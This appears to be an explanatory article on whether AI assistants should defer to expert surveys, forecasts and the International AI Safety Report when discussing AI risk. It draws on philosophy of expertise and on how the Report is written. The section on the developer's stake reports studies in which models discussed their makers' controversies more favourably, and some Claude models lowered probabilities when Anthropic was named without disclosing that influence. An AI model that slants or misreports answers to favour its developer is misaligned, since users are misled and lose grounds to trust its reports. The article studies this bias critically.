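# Deferring to expert surveys and synthesis reports when AI assistants answer questions about AI risk

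## What it means for an assistant to defer to experts on AI risk

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about AI itself, including how dangerous it may become, and the companies that build these assistants have financial and political interests in the answer. One proposal is that assistants should defer to outside experts on this subject by relying on reviews of the research, surveys of AI researchers and forecasters' estimates. Deference here means letting an expert source shape an answer.

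When a user asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, an assistant can give a number without consulting any source. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models, the systems underneath assistants, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk took the question word for word from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a poll of AI researchers, where the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

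Kauk doubts that the models reached 10% by independent judgment. The figure more likely reflects what people have written, including published expert polls, as modified by the developers' training. Only 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so a user would seldom learn where the figure came from, or that researchers' estimates vary much more than the models' do. The models Kauk tested had no web access and none of the standing instructions that companies add to their consumer products, so an assistant in everyday use may answer differently.

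### The developer's stake

OpenAI and Anthropic have a large commercial stake in public opinion about the danger of AI, because it affects how strictly governments regulate them. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on money in politics, values each company at close to $1 trillion.

A developer may gain from either a low or a high estimate of AI risk. In an October 2026 filing, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and regulation that would hurt its business, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. But Ortutay also describes AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by stressing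 safety. The same filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. A suspicious user could read a low figure from Anthropic's assistant as reassurance and a high one as marketing. The user cannot simply adjust for any bias, because its direction is unclear.

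People and companies in the AI industry also have political interests on both sides of the regulation debate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. In one New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting the same candidate.

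There is some evidence that such interests can affect assistants' answers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable each discussion was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies. On a scale where 1 would mean total partiality, the effect ranged from 0.15 for xAI to 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such effect. The experiment could not identify the cause, and in all four affected companies the newest model was the least partial.

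The probabilities that models give can also shift with the company named in the question. In one test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the number. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Because a model could reasonably have read the question as being about the named company, the researchers ran another test in which the company appeared only as a tag on a tweet. Two Claude models still favoured Anthropic. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found a bias towards the whole AI field. Models predicted a salary about 10% higher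 when only the job title changed, from a non-AI title to an AI one.

None of these experiments measured whether a developer's interest changes an assistant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The argument for outside sources therefore rests partly on analogy and partly on the usual reason for distrusting people who assess their own products. Users can look up a published expert figure, and a developer cannot change it by retraining a model, though the developer can still influence which source its assistant quotes. The sources are also not wholly outside the industry. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, although its writers kept full control of the text.

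### Reporting, weighing and adopting

An assistant can defer to a source with three degrees of strength. I use the 2023 survey, in which the median researcher gave an estimate of 5%, as the example for each.

In its weakest form, deference means reporting a source's view without adding any judgment. An assistant might say, "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%." This sentence is true as long as it reports the survey's figure accurately, even if every researcher in the survey was wrong about AI.

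An assistant that weighs a source treats it as one piece of evidence among others and reaches its own conclusion. It might say, "The researchers' median of 5% is some evidence, but they disagree widely and the main arguments are unresolved, so anything from 1% to 20% seems reasonable." The range here is only an illustration. To judge such a conclusion, a user needs to know what other evidence the assistant used and how much weight it gave the survey.

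An assistant adopts a source's view when it states that view as its own answer, such as "The chance is about 5%." This answer is true only if the researchers are right, and the user may not learn that it comes from a survey.

A small formula shows how weighing and adopting are related. Let *e* be the experts' figure, *a* the figure the assistant would give without them, and *w* a weight between 0 and 1. The answer is then

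*w* × *e* + (1 − *w*) × *a*.

If the experts' estimate *e* is 5%, the assistant's own estimate *a* is 10%, and the two are weighted equally, the assistant's answer is 7.5%. Giving *e* a weight of 1 means adopting the experts' estimate, and giving it a weight of 0 means ignoring it. An assistant that only reports the experts' estimate doesn't fit on this scale, because it doesn't commit to any probability.

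Real weighing is rarely as mechanical as this formula. Averaging makes sense when *a* contains information that *e* lacks, but if the models' 10% already reflects published polls, as Kauk thinks likely, an assistant that averages it with a poll counts some of the same opinions twice. It could help to withhold published estimates from a model's training and see whether its stated risk stays the same, as Kauk suggests.

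Reporting a survey's result avoids the double counting, but someone who asked for a probability and received the median will probably take it as the answer. The assistant will then have led them to adopt an estimate that it never formally endorsed.

### What has happened, what will happen and what should be done

How much expert sources can settle depends on the kind of question. They can settle many questions about what people have already observed, such as whether criminals use AI to commit fraud. Bengio and colleagues separate risks that have already produced documented harms from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. They judge that harms from scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. An assistant can therefore say without hedging that such misuse occurs, but should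 be tentative about how much of it there is. Observations also become outdated quickly. In the year before the February 2026 edition of their report, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a programmer under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour.

Experts cannot settle questions about the future in advance, including the user's question about catastrophe, but they can give reasons, rule out some errors and state how unsure they are. Bengio and colleagues, for example, say that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

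No expert source can settle what should be done, because the answer depends on values as well as facts. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They make no specific policy recommendations. Research can help estimate the size of each danger, but it cannot determine how much of one a country should accept to avoid the other.

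Some surveys ask experts what society should do. Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI risk. An assistant can correctly report that they hold this view. Their knowledge of AI supports their judgment of the problem, but it gives them no special authority over how a society spends its money. Researchers who call for more research may also benefit from it.

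Users usually mix these three kinds of question, as in "Should I be worried about AI?" A careful assistant could state the documented harms as facts, give the forecasts along with the disagreement about them, and leave the user to decide how much risk is worth worrying about.

### Three kinds of source

In a synthesis report, appointed experts review and summarise existing research for decision-makers. The main example for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, to which over 100 experts contributed. It is mostly prose that has been through several rounds of review, so it is more useful for questions about evidence than for a user who wants one number. According to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it, so a sentence that an assistant quotes from it is the result of a review process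 and may not be any particular expert's view.

A survey puts the same questions to many people and publishes the spread of their answers. Respondents don't have to reach a consensus, so their disagreements stay visible. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. They gave different wordings of some questions to random subsets of respondents to test how much wording affected the answers. They also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. They consider the predictions one important piece of evidence, but not a reliable guide to objective truth.

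A forecasting aggregate is a single figure, often a median, computed from many people's forecasts. It differs from a survey result mainly in who takes part and how. Organisers often recruit superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and may ask participants to exchange arguments and revise their numbers before the forecasts are combined. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose work Bengio and colleagues drew on for their scenarios, runs panels of this sort. These panels are attractive because the participants' earlier forecasts have been checked against events, but it is much harder to check whether skill on questions that resolve within months carries over to questions about human extinction.

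### Median and mean

Surveys and forecasting aggregates reduce many answers to one, and for AI risk the result depends heavily on the method used. If five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median, or middle answer, is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. If the most worried expert moves from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 21.6% and the median stays at 5%.

The median and mean are as far apart in real data. Among the 1,321 researchers whose answers Kauk used for comparison, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. An assistant could truthfully tell a user that "the typical AI researcher says 5%" or that "AI researchers say 16% on average", but the two would leave very different impressions. A developer could therefore convey its preferred answer without having the assistant say anything false.

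The median is less affected than the mean by careless or extreme answers, which is useful in a survey that takes respondents only minutes. The mean, 15.6% in the example, gives each figure equal weight, so it suits someone who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right probability. Neither shows how much the experts disagree. A user who hears only "5%" doesn't learn that one expert expects catastrophe and two consider it very unlikely.

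### Probabilities for an event that happens at most once

*p(doom)*, the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, is a subjective probability. We can check a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain by counting how many days with that forecast were wet, but we have no comparable set of cases for human extinction. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), *p(doom)* is difficult to estimate because there is no historical record or standard method, so each person combines their own views on how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how well governments will respond.

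Someone who gives a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe finds it as credible as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of twenty. The number also has to fit with the person's other beliefs. Nobody can consistently give 5% to "extinction or permanent disempowerment" and 8% to extinction alone, because the broader outcome includes the narrower one.

The number cannot be decisively tested. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe before 2100, another gives 40%, and none occurs. They had given that outcome 95% and 60%, so the evidence favours the lower estimate by only about 1.6 to 1. The survey question that Kauk reused is even harder to test because it has no end date, so no year without a catastrophe can settle it.

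The user's word "catastrophe" is also ambiguous, as is "doom", which people use to mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. The survey's 5% covers extinction and similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. It excludes a disaster that kills a million people but from which humanity recovers, which many users would call a catastrophe. An assistant that quotes the figure needs to say which outcomes it covers and whose estimate it is.

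## When deferring to experts is justified

It takes more justification to weigh or adopt an expert estimate than to report it. Philosophers disagree about whether non-experts should weigh experts' views or adopt them, how non-experts can tell good experts from bad ones, and how much evidence agreement among many experts provides.

### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) restates the case from her 2012 book for adopting the beliefs of an epistemic authority, meaning an authority over what to believe. She holds that an authority's belief gives people a reason that replaces their other reasons on the matter, which she calls pre-emption. People may defer in this way when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the question out themselves.

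Under pre-emption, a person still has her own reasons but doesn't weigh them. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is late and that a fine would be expensive, but she sets both facts aside. Pre-emption also requires that if the authority had believed something else, the person would have had the same reason to believe that instead, a condition that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes in its review of the book. An assistant that treated the 2023 survey of AI researchers this way would answer 5%, the survey's median, and would have answered 50% if that had been the median.

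The main argument for pre-emption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose an authority answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 44 questions, and the authority will be right on 32 of those. If the layperson always follows the authority, she gets 80 right. If she overrules it in a quarter of the disagreements, with no insight into which ones it got wrong, she loses 8 correct answers, gains 3 and ends with 75.

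Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects this argument but describes experiments that Zagzebski cites for it. A light flashes green 75% of the time, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a layperson who disagrees with an expert can also suspend judgment and so avoid an error. Zagzebski replies that experts can suspend judgment too, so the layperson still does best by adopting their views, including their doubts. An assistant that adopted Bengio and colleagues' open-ended view of AI progress up to 2030 would therefore not give a single forecast.

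### How to notice a bad authority

Lackey's central objection is that people who set aside all their own evidence have no way to notice when an authority is wrong. She imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as a moral authority. The pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer could recognize this claim as outrageous from everything else she knows about women and men, but pre-emption stops her from using that knowledge.

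Zagzebski answers that an authority can lose its standing by saying something outrageous. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient trusts the doctor less than her own belief that this is too many. Lackey responds that the patient is then weighing evidence, because she is comparing the prescription with what she already knows. Zagzebski's answer also fails in closed communities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously trust the group's teachings, because the group shaped the beliefs she uses to judge those teachings.

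Pre-emption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, because choosing the better-supported one would again mean weighing evidence. It can also leave people helpless if they later lose faith in their authority, because they had no reason to collect other evidence. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) finds a further problem when a person already agrees with the authority. If she has good reasons of her own, she would have to exchange them for the mere fact that an expert thinks the same.

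Lackey also denies that Raz's argument supports pre-emption. A layperson who treated the authority's word as evidence that nearly always outweighs her own would do about as well as someone who pre-empts, and she could do better. In the example above, if she overrules the authority on only five questions, where she has found what looks like a definite mistake, and is right on four of them, she ends with 83 correct answers. Raz assumed that the layperson has no other relevant information, but an assistant often has some, such as the date of a survey or a flaw in its wording.

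Lackey proposes instead that laypeople treat experts as advisers, as jurors treat expert witnesses, and weigh their testimony with the rest of the evidence. One objection is that a layperson may know nothing about a subject such as gunshot residue, and so have nothing to weigh the testimony against. Lackey answers that the layperson may still have evidence that the expert is reliable, which can justify relying on the expert very heavily. In the earlier weighting formula, *w* can come close to 1, but nobody should fix it at 1 in advance.

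Lackey's position is stronger for AI risk. Raz's argument depends on a range of cases in which the authority has done better than the layperson, and there are no such cases for human extinction. An assistant has better grounds to defer almost completely on harms that researchers have already documented.

Lackey also thinks that anyone who speaks as an expert must be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague and knowing nothing about the test results. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is true, but Lackey argues that she shouldn't flatly assert it, because she can't explain or defend it. An assistant that says "about 5%" without knowing who answered the survey or what the questions were has the same problem.

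### Choosing between experts

A novice who relies on experts still has to choose among them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how she can choose between two who disagree when she can't check most of what they say. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of expertise, interests and biases, and track records.

A novice who can't judge the experts' premises can still watch how they argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, that is some sign of greater expertise. Speed and polish are weaker signs, since coaching can produce both. Credentials help when they certify the relevant skill. Publications at leading AI conferences, for example, are evidence of a researcher's technical skill but not of her skill in forecasting.

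To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice has more difficulty detecting a bias that a whole field shares, because the colleagues who confirm an expert's view share it too. Goldman suggests that a research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, which could apply both to researchers who build AI and to those who study its dangers.

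Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can tell today whether it is true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. Novices can therefore identify experts by checking their past predictions, without becoming experts themselves. This works for short-range forecasts about AI but not for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to check a correct one.

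Goldman also distinguishes strong from weak expertise. Strong experts have many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can answer new ones, while weak experts know the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Nobody has shown strong expertise on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but many people have weak expertise. An assistant therefore has better reason to defer to them about what the evidence is and which arguments remain open than about the probability of a catastrophe.

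### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman warns novices against simply counting experts, because a guru and a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes provide only one opinion.

He makes the point with probabilities. Suppose an expert would assert a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Her assertion doubles the odds that the claim is true, because 0.8/0.4 = 2. When a second expert agrees, the odds rise by a further factor:

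P(second agrees | first asserts it, claim true) / P(second agrees | first asserts it, claim false).

A blind follower agrees whether the claim is true or false, so the follower's factor is 1 and the odds don't change. An equally reliable second expert who investigates separately contributes another factor of 2, for a total of 4. A colleague who critically studies the first expert's reasoning falls between these cases. If she would agree with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, her factor is 1.5 and the total is 3.

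In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that agreement can have value even without independence, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if a follower is good at choosing whom to follow, her choice is evidence that the leader is reliable. But a novice would need to know how she chose, and can't learn that from a head count.

### How many independent opinions a group provides

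A similar calculation applies when experts give numerical estimates. Suppose each of *n* experts gives the true value plus an error. The errors have a mean of zero and the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the experts' average is then

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* experts with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

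*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 100 experts and a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective number of independent experts is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

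Clemen and Winkler found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones (*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, 1985). An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones, which is close to the table's figure for a correlation of 0.3. Close agreement among similar experts can also make a forecast look more certain than it is, according to the article.

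Surveying more experts improves accuracy much less when their errors are correlated. The typical error of 100 experts' average would be a tenth of a single expert's if their errors were unrelated, but more than half of it if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. A survey of thousands of AI researchers can therefore measure very precisely what they think and still be no closer to the truth than the average of a few independent researchers.

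The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody knows how correlated the errors are in estimates of AI catastrophe, because measuring that would require questions with known answers. Researchers who read the same papers and hear the same arguments probably share some errors. The wide range of answers in the 2023 survey doesn't rule this out, because very different answers could all be too high, or too low, for the same reason. Errors are probably even more correlated among the language models that Kauk questioned, so their agreement on about 10% is far weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions would be.

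### When a consensus indicates knowledge

Some dependence between experts is useful. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects to Goldman's emphasis on independence because experts who criticise one another's work and divide up the research often reach better conclusions than they would alone. Under the variance formula, if discussion halved the variance of each expert's error but raised the correlation between errors from 0.3 to 0.5, the variance of 100 experts' average would still fall from 0.31σ² to 0.25σ².

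Miller argues that expert agreement supports a claim only when shared knowledge best explains the agreement, and experts sometimes agree for other reasons. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses, because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, although the real cause was a bacterium. Several separate factors supported the mistake, including the prestige of a scientist who had apparently refuted the bacterial theory and drug companies' interest in selling antacids.

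According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus when the experts share standards of evidence, several lines of evidence seem to converge, and the group is socially diverse. A consensus can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Agreement must be very wide, though not necessarily unanimous. AI researchers don't agree that widely on the probability of catastrophe. They come closer to a consensus on weaker claims, such as that research on reducing AI risk deserves more priority.

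Shared standards are weak for the probability of catastrophe, because researchers have no common method for estimating it. Miller discusses the view that agreement in a poll is accidental, because respondents answer for their own reasons, may understand the question differently, and can seem to agree more or less depending on its wording. He accepts that accidental agreement of this kind doesn't indicate knowledge. A synthesis report can do better because its contributors work on the same text, but they may settle on words that each of them reads differently. Miller's example is a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates agreed on terms such as "reproductive rights" but left the meaning of those terms open.

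Experts can still have a consensus on part of a subject. Physicists use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about reality, and Miller limits their consensus to the claims that all the interpretations share. AI researchers can likewise agree on the results of an experiment with today's models but disagree about what those results imply for more capable ones.

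Miller's condition of converging evidence requires that a group use methods that depend on different assumptions and not ignore any apparent contrary evidence. The case for catastrophic risk draws on theoretical arguments, experiments with existing models and trends in what AI can do. All three also need assumptions about future systems and about how people will respond to them, so one mistake in those assumptions could undermine them all. People have observed misuse directly, and the evidence on it converges better.

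Miller illustrates why diversity matters with an imagined case in which several kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded every one. The funding then explains the agreement better than knowledge does. The 2023 survey is weak on diversity because all its respondents came from AI research, a field whose members may share an interest in the answer. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* are a better source in this respect if they differ in discipline and financial ties as well as nationality. Agreement between developers' own researchers and people with no financial tie to AI would be the most persuasive.

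By these conditions, the number of researchers behind the median probability of catastrophe does little to support it. Miller stresses that failing his test doesn't make a view false. The experts may have good reasons, which an assistant can present to the user.

### Whether an assistant is a novice

Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to judge between experts, and she lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. An assistant that can read the underlying papers doesn't obviously fit this description. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two responses to conflicting experts, assessing the issue oneself and assessing the experts' reliability. Goldman prefers the second for novices because experts' training gives them such an advantage on the issue itself, but an assistant can attempt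 both.

The best argument for treating an assistant as more than a novice is that it can read every major survey, the full questionnaires and the criticisms of them, which few AI researchers have time to do. It can notice that two estimates refer to different outcomes, or that five articles all repeat one poll. It can therefore correct for some of the dependence between sources, which Goldman's novice cannot do. An assistant that does this well knows at least as much as an expert in the weak sense, and nobody has shown greater expertise about the probability of catastrophe.

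However, reading about a subject doesn't guarantee good judgment in it. Goldman's strong experts can also answer new questions correctly, and an assistant has no track record on AI catastrophe to show that it can. Its judgment may also reflect its developer's interests. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who argues that people who suspect their judgment is biased can't rely on further reflection to correct it, because the reflection may be biased too. They may do better to take a trustworthy person's word. A biased assistant could read fifty papers and find reasons in them for the answer it already favoured.

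This is a good reason to limit an assistant's freedom to overrule its sources, but not to ban it from criticising them. In the worked example, the layperson gained by overruling the authority only where she had found a specific mistake. An assistant could do the same by giving the published figure unchanged and then naming any flaw it has found, such as an ambiguous survey question. The user could check a named flaw much more easily than an unexplained adjustment from 5% to 8%.

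### Whether an assistant can be an authority

Users may defer to the assistant instead of to its sources. Zagzebski allows that an inanimate object such as a GPS system can be an authority, though a weaker one than a person, because relying on it involves no trust between people. Recent work on AI is more divided. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) opposes scholars who would grant AI systems authority over humans because the systems predict accurately, and argues that such systems cannot have genuine expertise. Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) argues that language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, points out that the usual definition of testimony requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. It also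 examines work, some from 2025 and 2026, that revises such concepts or invents new ones to fit AI.

Even on Zagzebski's more generous view, an assistant has no clear claim to authority on AI catastrophe. Drivers can trust a GPS because it has repeatedly brought them to the right address, but no user has comparable experience with an assistant's estimates of extinction risk. If Mizrahi is right about accountability, an assistant also has a reason to name its sources. The researchers who ran a survey can answer critics and correct their mistakes, but a user can hold them to account only if the assistant names them.

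## The International AI Safety Report

A team of about 30 people wrote the latest *International AI Safety Report*, and the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it. Other experts advised or commented, bringing the number of contributors to over 100, and 29 countries nominated advisers. If an assistant mentioned only the 100 experts and the 29 countries, the user would probably conclude that all the contributors agree with the text, which doesn't follow. How far an assistant should defer to the Report depends on who controlled its content and on the user's question, because the evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others.

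### From the Bletchley summit to the 2026 edition

The Report originated at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed at the summit to develop an independent international review of the evidence on advanced AI. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work.

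An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, after about six months' work by 75 experts. According to its conclusion, experts had no consensus on the likelihood or timing of the worst outcomes, such as humanity losing control of AI. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 and credits 100 experts as contributors.

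In October 2025 the report's team published its first "Key Update", on new AI capabilities and what they imply for risk. As Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) recounts, the team argued that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out in November. The second full edition, by Bengio and colleagues, appeared in February 2026. It runs to 220 pages and covers evidence published before December 2025.

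### Who writes, who comments and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the interim report and the first full edition, which give the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and content, including the wording. Each participating country nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the Chair and should meet at least twice for each report. The Chair first seeks consensus in the panel and decides alone if that fails. Panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

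The rules required a review before any later edition, so some details may have changed since. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The writing team drafts the text, led by the Chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads.
2. Outside specialists review early drafts.
3. The team sends a combined draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations.
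4. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and make the changes they think appropriate.

This procedure gives no reviewer a veto. The UK government said in 2024 that bodies such as the IPCC, the United Nations' climate assessment body, had inspired the Report's guiding principles. But governments have less power here than at the IPCC, where they approve the main summaries line by line, so a government can't force the writers to weaken an unwelcome finding. The disadvantage is that readers have to rely more on the judgment of the writers and the Chair.

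The UK government claims that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content of the 2025 edition. It would be more accurate to say that no company or government could dictate the text. Companies and governments commented on drafts, and the writers used the comments they thought necessary, so both had influence if that includes persuasion. The July 2025 list of panel members on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page includes several professors but also officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI and the head of Israel's national AI plan. The UK also hosts part of the secretariat, which under the 2024 rules advises the Chair on choosing writers and coordinates edits after the panel has commented.

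### Whose views the Report represents

Official descriptions of the Report differ on how many people wrote it. In the 2026 edition, the description of the process puts the writing team at "over 30 members", while the introduction puts it at over 100 by including the advisory panel and other contributors. The contributor list supports the smaller figure, with 33 writers besides the Chair. An assistant that attributes a sentence to "100 experts" is therefore crediting it to many people who may only have commented on a draft and who, according to the disclaimer, do not necessarily agree with the sentence.

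It is debatable whether the Report represents AI researchers as a whole or mainly those already worried about AI. Its Chair, Yoshua Bengio, is clearly worried. In July 2026, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* quoted him, as co-chair of the new UN Panel on AI, saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and asked for licensing of the most advanced AI and compulsory liability insurance.

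Bengio tries to keep his roles as researcher and Chair separate. In his interview with Transformer, he specified that he was making some remarks only as a researcher, including that he doesn't know whether anyone will solve the alignment problem (making AI systems act as people intend) before AI transforms society. But he has so much authority over the report that his own views could still affect it, perhaps more through the choice of writers and topics than through any single sentence.

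None of the 33 writers lists an affiliation with a company that builds leading AI models. Eighteen work at universities or academic research institutes. Many of the other 15 work at organisations that study the risks or governance of AI, such as SaferAI, Apollo Research, Forethought and the Centre for the Governance of AI. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take such jobs, so these writers may share some errors. Five of the writers' employers, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, are also listed as civil society reviewers. Their reviews are probably less independent than those of organisations without a writer on the team.

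However, the contributors include prominent sceptics. Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser for both that edition and the interim report. The two Princeton computer scientists argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, was also a senior adviser in 2026. The writers therefore had access to strong arguments from both sides.

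The sceptics' participation doesn't show that they accept the result. Under the 2024 rules, only members of the Expert Advisory Panel could have a disagreement noted, and Narayanan was not a member. That the interim report records no dissent from him is therefore weak evidence that he agreed with it.

The best evidence against a strong bias is that the report is more cautious than the speeches of its Chair, Yoshua Bengio. The International AI Safety Report says that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control and that some experts find such scenarios implausible, and it doesn't recommend licensing or any other policy. The comparison is imperfect, because Bengio gave his Security Council speech seven months later, after AI agents had caused serious incidents.

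### The role of AI companies

Bengio excluded company input from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He acknowledged that companies were driving most of the progress in AI and contributing to research on its risks, and invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. By 2026 the reviewers included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

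Companies can correct technical mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they can also press for wording that suits them. The published description of the process doesn't show which comments came from companies or how the writers answered them, so readers can't check whether a company's comment changed a particular finding.

Companies probably have more influence through the evidence they supply. Much of what outsiders know about the newest models comes from tests by their developers, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information secret. The interim report puts an asterisk on every source that an AI company published and every preprint with at least half its authors from AI companies. The 2026 edition also uses asterisks, so an assistant can check whether a finding relies on company research, which is particularly useful when the same company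 built the assistant.

### Dissent and a narrower scope

Only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, recorded a disagreement with the interim report. On its "Differing views" page, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text didn't treat the future of AI as fixed, but he thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever people did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously.

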